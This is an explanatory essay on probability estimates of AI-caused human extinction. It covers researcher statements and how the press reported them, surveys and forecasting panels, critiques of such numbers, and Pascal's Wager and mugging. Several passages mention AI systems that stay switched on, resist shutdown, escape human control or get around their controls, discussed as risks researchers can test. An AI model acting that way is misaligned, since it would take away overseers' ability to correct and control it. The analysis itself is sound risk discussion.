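Some people refuse to give a number for other reasons. An executive can expect headlines for saying 10%, or critics quoting the figure back after the next accident for saying 0.1%. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at two rival laboratories, claimed in September that many executives and senior researchers in the industry choose their words for the press "to sound sensible" while expressing fear in private. His claim is hearsay and does not mention Ibrahim, but it is a reason not to be reassured when an executive won't give a number.

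Any credence about an unprecedented event is partly a guess, though her objection to guessing is understandable. An interviewer can ask for a bound instead of an exact figure. Someone who won't choose between 2% and 20% may still say whether the chance is above one in a thousand.

### What the Anthropic researchers wrote

Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. The next day, Axios wrote in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that AI researchers had acknowledged "a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity in the next decade". The posts that prompted the article do not contain the word "non-zero". The article quotes three researchers, only one of whom gave a number.

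Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". "Could" is a verbal probability like "possible", and he was describing other people's beliefs as well as his own. In his interviews, too, he seems to have given dates but no percentage. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he calls the word "doom" silly and says serious leaders in the industry are on record about the potential for human extinction.

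Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or getting AI systems to do what their developers intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising advanced AI, gave no figure but added that developers believe their technology could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", possibly in the next few years.

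"Non-zero" accurately describes all three statements, but it leaves out the only number in them. Hubinger's figure is a lower bound, so 11% and 60% would both be consistent with it. A reader who takes "non-zero" to mean one in a thousand underestimates his probability by a factor of at least a hundred. The *Axios* article then lists several other people's estimates, most of them 10% or higher, but omits Hubinger's.

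The researchers also had different periods in mind. "The end of the decade" was at most about four years away, while "within the next decade" runs to 2036. Only Hubinger used the ten-year period that Axios attributed to researchers in general. His estimate for that period is at least ten times the 1% per decade that Häggström's figure would imply if the risk were spread evenly. The difference is even larger when comparing the same outcome, because Hubinger's estimate covers only the death of all humans, while Häggström's also includes other existential catastrophes.

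Hubinger's number is about future superintelligence. In a follow-up that NDTV quotes, he wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Coxon told CNN much the same, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. If Hubinger sees, for example, a 50% chance of superintelligence within the decade and practically no risk without it, then his overall figure of more than 10% implies a risk of more than 20% if superintelligence arrives.

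Other outlets printed Hubinger's number, but some got it wrong. Scripps News' *‘Gambling with our lives’* reported that he believed the chance was under 10%, which reverses his meaning. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) carries an AFP story that correctly presents the estimate as his own, but the list of key facts above it attributes the estimate to Anthropic. Hubinger had written "I personally think", and the company declined to comment on the posts, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds*. The surest way to check the number is to read the post, which Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn’t the Only One* reproduces in full.

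### What the words stood for

| Speaker and date | Words | What they stood for |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi, 1939 | "remote possibility" | 10%, for a chain reaction |
| Musk, May 2023 | "a small likelihood", "not zero" | A small probability, with no figure |
| Musk, October 2024 | "aren't zero" | 10–20%, for AI that "goes bad" |
| Musk, July 2026 | "not zero" | No current estimate |
| Ibrahim, August 2026 | "not zero" | A refusal to estimate |
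| Axios, September 2026 | "a non-zero chance" | A reporter's summary of three posts, one of which said more than 10% |

Musk explicitly called the probability "small" when he said it was "not zero" in May 2023. In Riyadh, he used almost the same phrase alongside a figure of 10–20%, so even the same speaker's past use of the phrase is a poor guide to what it means the next time. When a speaker gives neither a number nor a word like "small", as with Ibrahim, a reader who wants a probability has to get it from another source.

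## Checking the number against surveys and forecasts

Most AI researchers who answer surveys do not think the probability of an existential catastrophe is very small. In the newest large survey, half put it at 10% or more, but about a quarter put it at 1% or less. People with strong records in forecasting competitions tend to give lower figures than AI researchers. Some critics think all these numbers are too unreliable to guide policy.

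### What AI researchers answer

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, published its latest results in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses belonging to researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and 1,580 people remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

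The main question was how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no time limit. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled this question with two variants, 51% of the 1,489 respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania reports that the 25th percentile in what is evidently the same survey was 1%, and that the highest answers reached 100%.

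In the 2023 survey the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, so the median doubled while the mean rose by only two percentage points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a fairly small share of respondents change their answers. The two rounds also surveyed researchers who had published in different years, so the change doesn't show that individual researchers became more worried.

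The researchers who responded to the survey may be unusually concerned about AI. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presented the 2023 results, objected that only 15% of those invited had responded, and suggested that researchers who don't worry about AI might never have opened the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies to a related objection, that people dropped out partway through, by reporting that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. This suggests that dropouts had little effect on the results, but the figure doesn't include people who ignored the invitation.

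About three quarters of respondents gave more than 1%. If the true median among everyone invited were 1%, response bias could explain this only if researchers with estimates above 1% were about three times as likely to respond as the rest. This is possible, but the typical researcher's estimate would still be one in a hundred, far above one in a million. There may also be a bias in the other direction. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies publish less than they used to. Several of their employees have expressed serious concern.

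People who choose to attend an event about AI risk can give much higher estimates than researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* reports that attendees answered a slightly altered version of the AI Impacts question before the event (2026). Their mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023.

Surveys that ask about attitudes instead of probabilities have more mixed results. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Some respondents must have agreed with both statements, which are compatible, since someone who thinks the chance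 of catastrophe is 2% may want colleagues to work on the risk and still find talk of 50% exaggerated.

Field also found that the least concerned participants knew the least about AI safety research. Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may go looking for the arguments, and a survey taken at one time can't easily separate the two explanations. Among all participants, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence, or had only heard the name. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as staying switched on.

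Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open question. A person can, without contradiction, put the probability of catastrophe at 10% and name something else as their main concern, such as misinformation, because it is already happening. In AI Impacts' survey, 83% considered the spread of false information a substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

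Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) describes an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers about AI that can improve itself. About 30% considered it very plausible that such a system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% somewhat plausible. Only 8% said it was not at all plausible. These answers can't be converted into numerical probabilities because "plausible", like "possible", has no fixed numerical value.

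### A pair of questions

AI Impacts' 2023 survey contained an unintended test of how wording affects the answer. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Others estimated the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause this. The median was 5% for the first question and 10% for the second.

Losing control of advanced AI is only one way that AI advances could cause extinction, so it is inconsistent to think extinction from loss of control is more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two questions, so any given respondent may not have been inconsistent. The second question probably drew higher answers because naming a cause makes extinction easier to imagine. A reporter could truthfully have given either 5% or 10% as AI researchers' estimate of the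 risk.

The median answer was still 5% when the first question asked only about the next 100 years, according to IFLScience, which mislabels the medians as means. Perhaps most researchers expect any catastrophe to happen within a century. Or they may have paid little attention to the time limit, in which case dividing their answers into risks per decade would be misleading.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* covers criticism that the survey's framing makes the danger seem greater than it is. Asking about extinction may well put the idea into people's heads. But AI Impacts also asked how good or bad human-level AI would be for humanity, mentioning extinction only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. On that question, 38% of respondents gave the extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance, compared with 41–51% on questions directly about extinction or disempowerment.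 The direct wording seems to raise the answers somewhat, but most of the concern remains without it.

### Why the median and mean differ

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by how many there are. They differ by a factor of about three in the 2023 survey because a minority gave very high answers. Five invented researchers can reproduce this. If their estimates are 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60%, the median is 5% and the mean is

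(0.1 + 1 + 5 + 15 + 60) / 5 = 16.2%.

If the most worried researcher lowers her estimate from 60% to 20%, the mean falls to 8.2% and the median stays at 5%. If the least worried researcher instead lowers his estimate from 0.1% to one in a billion, the median stays the same and the mean falls by only 0.02 percentage points. Probabilities can't go below zero, so someone who is extremely confident that AI is safe has little effect on the mean.

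Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean, which here is the fifth root of the product of the five estimates. It comes to 3.4% for the original group, but falls to 0.2% if the least worried researcher says one in a billion. The geometric mean is therefore sensitive to a single very low estimate, much as the ordinary mean is to a single very high one.

The median describes the typical researcher well. If you think each of the five researchers is equally likely to be right, your own probability should be the ordinary mean of their estimates. That is a strong assumption, since it gives the person at 60% as much weight as the person at 5%, but it explains why the mean can matter more than the median in a decision.

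### Panels of forecasters

Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting competitions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with other experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The superforecasters' median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and their median for AI killing at least 10% of humanity was 2.1%. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) quotes both figures. The tournament's AI experts gave much higher medians of 3% and 12%.

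Neither group clearly deserves more trust. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within months or a few years, and nobody has a track record at predicting a century ahead. The AI experts knew more about the technology, but people who choose to study AI risk tend to be worried about it before they start.

The institute now runs a regular panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In May and June 2026 it asked about a catastrophe in which AI causes the deaths of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Forecasters gave separate answers for a world in which AI progress up to 2030 is slow, leaving AI as a capable assistant, and one in which it is rapid, with AI matching or surpassing the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

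| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Someone who holds these views, and thinks the two worlds are equally likely and the only possibilities, would put the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 6%. Someone who is sure that progress will be slow would put it at 2%. Much of the disagreement about catastrophe may therefore be about how quickly AI will improve.

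These figures are better read as a rough upper limit on the chance of extinction, since any fairly sudden extinction would also meet the 10% threshold. They are not probabilities of existential catastrophe, because humanity could recover after losing a tenth of its people.

Superforecasters don't dismiss AI risks in general. Their median probability that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by 2050 was 70%, compared with 62% for the experts and 35% for the general public.

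A new project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, gets its forecasts from AI systems. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that these forecasts put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. The numbers resemble the human forecasts, but they aren't independent evidence if the systems learned from what human forecasters had written.

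Reports of a "10% chance of catastrophe" can refer to different things. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years without further safeguards. There, "catastrophic" means more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. AI Impacts' median of 10% is for extinction or something comparably permanent, with no deadline. The 10% from LEAP assumes rapid progress.

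### Four well-known estimates

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, told BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that 10% "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the next ten years. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) also quotes him as saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Hinton was accepting a number as reasonable, which is weaker than offering his own, but NDTV reports that he says there is a 10% chance.

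Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". According to Field, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99%, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, considers it effectively zero.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Period | Date |
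|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | September 2026 |
| Amodei | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given | September 2025 |
| LeCun | Effectively zero | Existential catastrophe | None given | Cited in 2025 |
| Yampolskiy | 99% | Existential catastrophe | None given | Cited in 2025 |

A figure like Yampolskiy's is hard to interpret without a time period. A risk of 5% a year compounds to about 99% over ninety years, so someone could say "99%" without expecting a catastrophe soon. The outcome Amodei describes is also vague enough to include disasters from which humanity would recover.

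LeCun and Yampolskiy seem to disagree mainly about what will happen and how. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today. LeCun expects AI to develop gradually, with people countering each new danger. For instance, a personal AI assistant would block another AI's attempts at persuasion, as a spam filter blocks junk mail. Yampolskiy thinks that permanent control would require hugely complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and that people would get no second chance after a failure.

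These arguments don't fully support either man's number. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody can guarantee safety forever, the probability of catastrophe is nonzero, but to reach his number he also needs the premise that a fatal failure is almost certain to happen eventually. LeCun's examples of past countermeasures show that people often deal with new dangers in time, but a method that has often worked can still fail. Their underlying disagreement is about how quickly AI will become more capable and whether people can recover from mistakes along the way. Evidence on both questions could emerge well before anyone learns whether humanity survives.

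### The case against the numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not rely on any of these figures. They first made the case in 2024 and republished it in AI as Normal Technology in autumn 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider three ways a forecaster might convince a skeptic and think all three fail for existential risk from AI.

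The inductive method is to count how often an event happened in a set of similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political events are harder to classify, but forecasters can treat a possible Greek exit from the euro as an example of a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. For AI, people have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these is evidence about whether humans will build superintelligence or lose control of it.

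The deductive method calculates the probability from a trustworthy model of how the event would happen. In a story by Arthur Conan Doyle, Sherlock Holmes gives exactly a two-thirds chance of catching a suspect, because he has worked out that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Scientists can do something similar for asteroid impacts, because they understand the physics well and have past impacts to learn from. No comparable theory exists for AI. Researchers can multiply the probabilities of several steps, as in the study of power-seeking AI mentioned earlier, but they still need a basis for each of those probabilities.

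That leaves subjective judgment, in which forecasters weigh everything they know and choose a number. Narayanan and Kapoor object that no validated method produces these numbers, although stating them as percentages suggests that one does. Even a good forecasting record gives limited support for small probabilities. Suppose a forecaster has called 100 events 1% likely and none has happened. That would occur 37% of the time if 1% was right, so the record can barely distinguish a true 1% from 0.01%, a difference that matters enormously when the event is extinction.

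Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about political legitimacy. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the LEAP panel. They argue that a government that restricts the release of AI models disadvantages people who would have benefited from them, and owes those people an explanation. An expert estimate of 10% is not enough unless the experts can justify it.

Others have made similar complaints. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor at UNSW Canberra, called such percentages "absolutely unscientific" in an AFP report published by Prothom Alo as *Doomsday tech*. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told Scripps News that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who did much of the research on superforecasters, tests predictions by setting a deadline and waiting, but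 Harford points out that this method is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die.

### Replies

A government that permits an AI model because extinction seems too remote has judged its probability, even if it refuses to state a number, and it owes an explanation to the people who would bear the risk. Writing down the number makes that judgment easier to criticize. This is a good reply to anyone who wants to ban probabilities from the discussion, but Narayanan and Kapoor ask only that policymakers remember the numbers are guesses.

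Rough estimates may also be good enough for some decisions. A commenter on Hanania's article argues that policy should be much the same whether the chance of extinction is 2% or 17%, and should aim to cut the risk by a few orders of magnitude. That seems right for cheap measures, such as better testing. The argument is less convincing for expensive restrictions, and it doesn't help when people disagree over whether the risk is 10% or one in a million.

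Another commenter notes that some forecasters may give low numbers because they expect governments to step in. If so, it would be a mistake to cite those numbers as a reason for governments to do nothing, because they don't measure the baseline risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if nobody does anything further.

Khlaaf's objection is partly right. Humanity's survival over the next decade would do little to settle who was correct. Someone who now considers a 10% risk over the decade and practically no risk equally likely to be the right estimate should, after ten safe years, lower their confidence in the 10% view only from 50% to 47%. But the steps leading to a catastrophe are easier to test. Researchers can check whether AI systems resist being shut down or get around their controls, and forecasters can be scored on smaller disasters. Harford sees this as an advantage of the new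 AI forecasting project, which also covers losses of a thousand lives or a billion pounds.

### "Unknown" and "very small"

If Narayanan and Kapoor are completely right, we can't use Hinton's 10%, LeCun's near-zero figure or the superforecasters' 0.38% to judge the size of the risk. Someone who discards the high estimates as unreliable therefore has to discard the low ones too.

In a passage quoted by The Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz, who wrote *Prophecy* (2026), says that predictions vary widely "because we are clueless", but also that the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. Cluelessness is no reason to prefer their lower figure, though she may have other good reasons for doing so.

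Past inventions are evidence that superintelligence is safe only if they are a relevant reference class for it. A skeptic relies on that assumption when arguing by induction that the probability of extinction must be tiny because it has never happened and no invention has ever come close to causing it.

Doubt about a high estimate lowers it only in proportion to the doubt, as doubt about moral realism did in Häggström's argument. If you think the true figure is equally likely to be about 10% or negligible, your own probability should be about 5%. To get below 0.1%, you would have to be more than 99% confident that the true figure is negligible.

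Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate a weakness in this arithmetic. They imagine announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land on Earth within ten years. If you gave their announcement even a 1% chance of being right, you would get a 0.8% chance of an alien landing, which is absurd. A number deserves weight only if there are reasons behind it, and they offer none for the aliens. For AI there are at least arguments to examine, including Häggström's opening ones about goals and control, and several companies are trying to build the technology. How much weight the 10% deserves depends on how good those arguments are.

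Some people who reject the numbers conclude only that the risk is unknown. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* (2026) calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" but says it would be unwise to dismiss the fears completely. In the Svenska Dagbladet poll, according to Omni, respondents who thought too little was known for an estimate were a separate group from those who considered the risk low. To justify calling the risk low, a person needs an argument about AI itself, such as LeCun's view that development will be gradual enough for people to correct their mistakes.

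## Telling whether an argument is a Pascal's Wager

Critics often dismiss concern about AI as a Pascal's Wager without discussing any estimate of the risk. If the comparison is fair, they don't need one, because the Wager is meant to work whatever the probability is. Knowing the original argument and its modern version, Pascal's mugging, helps in judging whether the comparison is fair.

### Pascal's argument

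The seventeenth-century French mathematician Blaise Pascal set out the Wager in his *Pensées*, a collection of notes that he never finished. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal’s Wager* explains, he thought that reason could not settle whether God exists. He argued that people should believe in God anyway, because it is the best bet. In modern terms, the argument has three premises:

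1. You can wager for God or against God, and the outcomes have the values in the table below.
2. You should give God's existence a probability above zero.
3. You should choose the option with the highest expected value.

| | God exists | God does not exist | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | Infinite | Finite | Infinite |
| Wager against God | Finite | Finite | Finite |

If *p* is the probability that God exists, and *c* is the finite value of having believed in vain, the expected value of wagering for God is

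*p* × ∞ + (1 − *p*) × *c* = ∞.

The result is the same whether *p* is one in two or one in a trillion. Pascal first compared God's existence to a coin toss, then realized that the exact probability made no difference. Everyone is supposed to accept the Wager except those who give God's existence a probability of exactly zero. Pascal's second premise is therefore that the probability is nonzero, which may be one reason the word "nonzero" makes people think of him.

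### Many gods, infinite rewards and coin tosses

The best-known objection is that Pascal considered only one God. Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way. There might also be a god who rewards only atheists, and then betting on Pascal's God would forfeit an infinite reward. Some philosophers reply that when several options have infinite expected value, you should bet on the most probable god. This rule is sensible, but Pascal did not include it, and it makes the choice depend on how probable each god is.

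Other critics doubt that any reward can be infinitely valuable. Standard decision theory excludes such rewards through an assumption called continuity. Suppose you prefer salvation to a dollar, and a dollar to nothing. Continuity requires that some gamble between salvation and nothing be exactly as good as the dollar. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, point out that if salvation is infinitely valuable there is no such gamble, because even the slightest chance of salvation beats the dollar. With a finite reward, the probability matters. If believing means giving up ten happy years and salvation would give you a million, you should wager only if the probability of salvation is above one in 100,000.

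The mixed strategies objection accepts Pascal's premises but denies that his conclusion follows. If you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads, your expected value is the same as if you had wagered for God outright, because half of infinity is still infinity. The same is true if you wager for God only when you win a lottery with a million tickets. Even ignoring the Wager has infinite expected value, provided there is some chance that you will end up believing anyway. If all your options are equally good, Pascal has given you no reason to choose his. His infinity makes a 10% chance of salvation worth as much as a 90% chance, though the 90% chance seems obviously better, so philosophers who want to rescue the Wager have to replace the infinity with a different kind of quantity.

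### Pascal's mugging

A finite stake can cause a similar problem. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who threatens to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless he is given five dollars. In this notation, 3^3 is 27, and 3^^3 is 3^27, or 7,625,597,484,987. The next number, 3^^^3, is a tower of exponents with that many threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is vastly larger again.

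Wilder threats should be less believable, but Yudkowsky argues that their probability may not fall as fast as the number of victims grows. One way to formalize the idea that simpler explanations are more likely is to halve a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit of information needed to describe it. Twenty extra bits make it about a million times less probable. But some enormous numbers, such as 3^^^^3, have very short descriptions. If adding this number to a threat takes 100 bits, the threat becomes about 10³⁰ times less probable, while the number of victims grows by a vastly larger factor.

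Yudkowsky would not hand over the five dollars. He worried about an AI that followed such calculations literally, and admitted he had no satisfactory solution.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which contains 10 livres, promising to return with more the next day. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger will keep his word, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the contents. At that probability, Pascal could expect 20 livres for his 10. He still refuses, because he doubts that the mugger has 20,000 livres. So far, Pascal avoids giving up his wallet by assigning lower probabilities to larger promises.

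The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can provide any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true, and that the mugger would keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). The contents of the wallet are worth one happy day to him. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) extra happy days, so Pascal's expected gain is

10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸ − 1 = 99 happy days.

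Pascal sees no flaw in the mathematics and hands over his wallet.

The mugger asks for Pascal's probability before he names the reward, so if Pascal had said 10⁻²⁶, the mugger could have offered 10²⁸ days for the same expected gain. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky complained that Bostrom's reward was too small to show the real difficulty, because he would give a random person less than a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of having such powers. At 10⁻¹⁹, for example, the expected gain from Bostrom's offer is a tenth of a day, so Pascal should keep his wallet.

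### Four tests

The Wager and the mugging suggest four questions to ask about any argument that combines a huge stake with an uncertain outcome:

1. Does the conclusion survive any cut in the probability?
2. Does the probability have no support apart from the stake?
3. Do opposite possibilities cancel it out?
4. Is it too small for anyone to estimate?

An argument is Pascalian if its conclusion stays the same no matter how small the probability is. The remaining questions are about other weaknesses of the Wager or the mugging, which an argument can have without being Pascalian.

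### Cutting the probability

Suppose two people argue for the same AI safety program. One counts only the eight billion people alive today, while the other also counts 10⁴⁰ people who might live in the future.

| Probability of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive today | Expected loss with 10⁴⁰ future lives |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 800 million | 10³⁹ |
| 0.1% | 8 million | 10³⁷ |
| One in a million | 8,000 | 10³⁴ |
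| One in a trillion | 0.008 | 10²⁸ |

If the program removed the risk completely, and the same money could save 100,000 people from malaria, then for the person who counts only present lives, the program would be the better choice at 10% and 0.1%, and malaria prevention would be better at the two lower probabilities. The break-even point is one in 80,000, though it would be higher for a real program, which would remove only part of the risk. For the person who counts future lives, the program is better in every row and stays better until the probability falls below 10⁻³⁵, so only this person's argument is Pascalian.

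The second argument's conclusion would fail if the probability were cut far enough, because 10⁴⁰ is finite. But nobody could give a reason to think that the probability is 10⁻³⁶ rather than 10⁻³⁴. Hájek and Jackson make a related point about the Wager, which they think doesn't need an infinite reward. Among the finite number of people Pascal might hope to persuade, someone has the lowest positive credence in God, and a finite reward large enough to persuade that person would persuade all the others too. When the stake is finite, the useful question is therefore whether the conclusion holds after every cut to the probability that anyone could defend.

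A person can care about future generations without relying on them in an argument. Someone who puts the risk at 10% has a strong case from present lives alone. To find out what the argument depends on, you can ask what the person would recommend if the probability were one in a trillion.

Häggström seems to have rejected Pascalian reasoning as early as 2016. Debunking Denialism's hostile review of *Here Be Dragons* describes a thought experiment from the book. The US president learns that a lunatic in Germany has a one in a million chance of being able to set off a doomsday weapon, and must decide whether to kill everyone in Germany with nuclear weapons to prevent it. If humanity's future contains 10¹⁶ lives, one of the figures Bostrom has used, the bombing saves ten billion lives in expectation and kills about 80 million people. Häggström would not bomb Germany, because he thinks some acts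 are wrong however many lives they would save in expectation. Someone who counts only the eight billion people alive today would reach the same answer without this principle, because the bombing would save only 8,000 of them in expectation.

### Support apart from the stake

Bostrom's mugger offers no evidence of his powers except his word, his pale face and his black clothes. Pascal takes the claim seriously only because the reward is so large. He would have dismissed a promise to fix his roof by magic. A good way to check whether another argument works like this is to imagine a smaller stake and see whether the probability still seems worth discussing.

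Being unable to rule something out is not a reason to expect it. Leben, in *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), recalls that before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, opponents sued to stop them because it might create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, though none called it impossible. The opponents still needed a reason to expect a black hole, beyond the fact that physicists hadn't ruled it out.

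The arguments about AI control and goals do not depend on how bad the outcome would be. They would give just as much reason to expect an AI to escape human control if the escape would cause only a week of power cuts. These arguments may be weak, but they are about AI. Someone who says only that the chance of extinction is nonzero and that extinction would be terrible has given no such reason to expect it. Häggström's 2021 argument concludes only that the probability is nonzero, so a reader who wants to act on it also needs his reasons for thinking the probability is around 10%.

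### Opposite possibilities

In the many gods objection, one god's reward for believing cancels another's reward for not believing. The mugging has a similar weakness, because someone who secretly plans to kill vast numbers of people if you pay is about as believable as someone who will kill them if you refuse. A commenter on *Pascal's Mugging* noted that typing "QWERTYUIOP" might conceivably cause endless suffering somewhere, but this is no reason to avoid typing it, since doing so might just as easily prevent such suffering.

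But with stakes this large, the cancellation has to be almost exact. If a threat has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and its opposite 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰, the difference is 10⁻²¹, still enough for 3^^^^3 lives to outweigh everything else. Another commenter argued that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, which would make the mugger's threat more likely than its opposite.

According to Debunking Denialism, Häggström used the title of section 10.4 of his book to deny that he was making a Pascal's Wager. In that section he appealed to cancellation, arguing that the many gods objection defeats the Wager but not the case for reducing existential risk. The reviewer replies that people can invent any number of doomsday scenarios, such as the lunatic in Germany, and that an analogy can hold without matching in every detail.

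The second reply is fair, since one difference between two arguments does not prove that they are different in kind. The first reply is weaker, because the lunatic is an additional danger and nothing about him suggests that working on AI safety is harmful. To cancel the case for safety work, a critic needs some reason to think that it is about as likely to cause a catastrophe as to prevent one. Safety work could, for example, help companies build dangerous systems sooner. That possibility deserves its own estimate, but the harm is unlikely to match the benefit exactly.

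Leben offers the most direct comparison between AI risk and the Wager. He first presents an argument against creating AI with general intelligence. The argument is that any plausible chance of an infinite loss outweighs every finite benefit, that the destruction of humanity would be an infinite loss, and that AI has a plausible chance of causing it. He finds all of this extremely credible, but he also thinks it plausible that humanity will go extinct because it failed to create superintelligent AI. He illustrates this with Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question" (1956), in which people try to survive the end of the universe with the help of AI. In his view, the two infinite losses cancel out, which leaves the finite benefits of AI, such as an end to poverty and disease, as the reason to create it.

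This last step conflicts with the arithmetic of infinity. If creating AI and not creating it both have an expected value of minus infinity, adding a finite benefit to one leaves it at minus infinity, so the two are still tied. The tie also depends on treating extinction as an infinite loss. Suppose the loss is eight billion lives, and the risk of extinction this century is 10% if we create superintelligence and 1% from other causes if we don't. The difference is nine percentage points, or 720 million expected deaths, which has to be weighed against the benefits of AI. The end of the universe is also so far off that waiting a century to build superintelligence would hardly affect anyone's chances of surviving it.

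Leben's plausibility threshold excludes fears like the black hole, so his argument would fail if the probability were low enough. Above the threshold, though, the probability makes no difference. He would treat a 50% chance of extinction the same as a barely plausible one, so his argument is Pascalian over most of the range of probabilities.

### Probabilities too small to estimate

A probability can be tiny and still be easy to calculate. The chance that 20 fair coin tosses come up in one particular order is 1 in 1,048,576. Lottery organizers can calculate even smaller chances because they know how many combinations there are. Bostrom's Pascal has nothing to count, so instead of 1 in 10 quadrillion he could just as well have said 1 in 10 trillion, which would have made his expected gain a thousand times larger.

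In *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, Ozy Brennan suggests that people can reason fairly well about chances of 1 in 100, and even 1 in 10,000 with some practice, but only confuse themselves at 1 in a billion. At that level, a person would have to consider possibilities such as human extinction being good because it lets ecstatically happy, intelligent crabs evolve.

Brennan connects this to the optimizer's curse. People who pick the option that looks best out of many tend to pick one whose value they have overestimated. Suppose 100 projects each have a one in a trillion chance of preventing a catastrophe, and analysts' estimates are often wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction. The project with the highest estimate will probably appear to have a chance of about one in a billion, although it is no better than the rest. If the true chance is around 10%, an estimate can be too high by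 a factor of ten at most, because no probability exceeds 100%.

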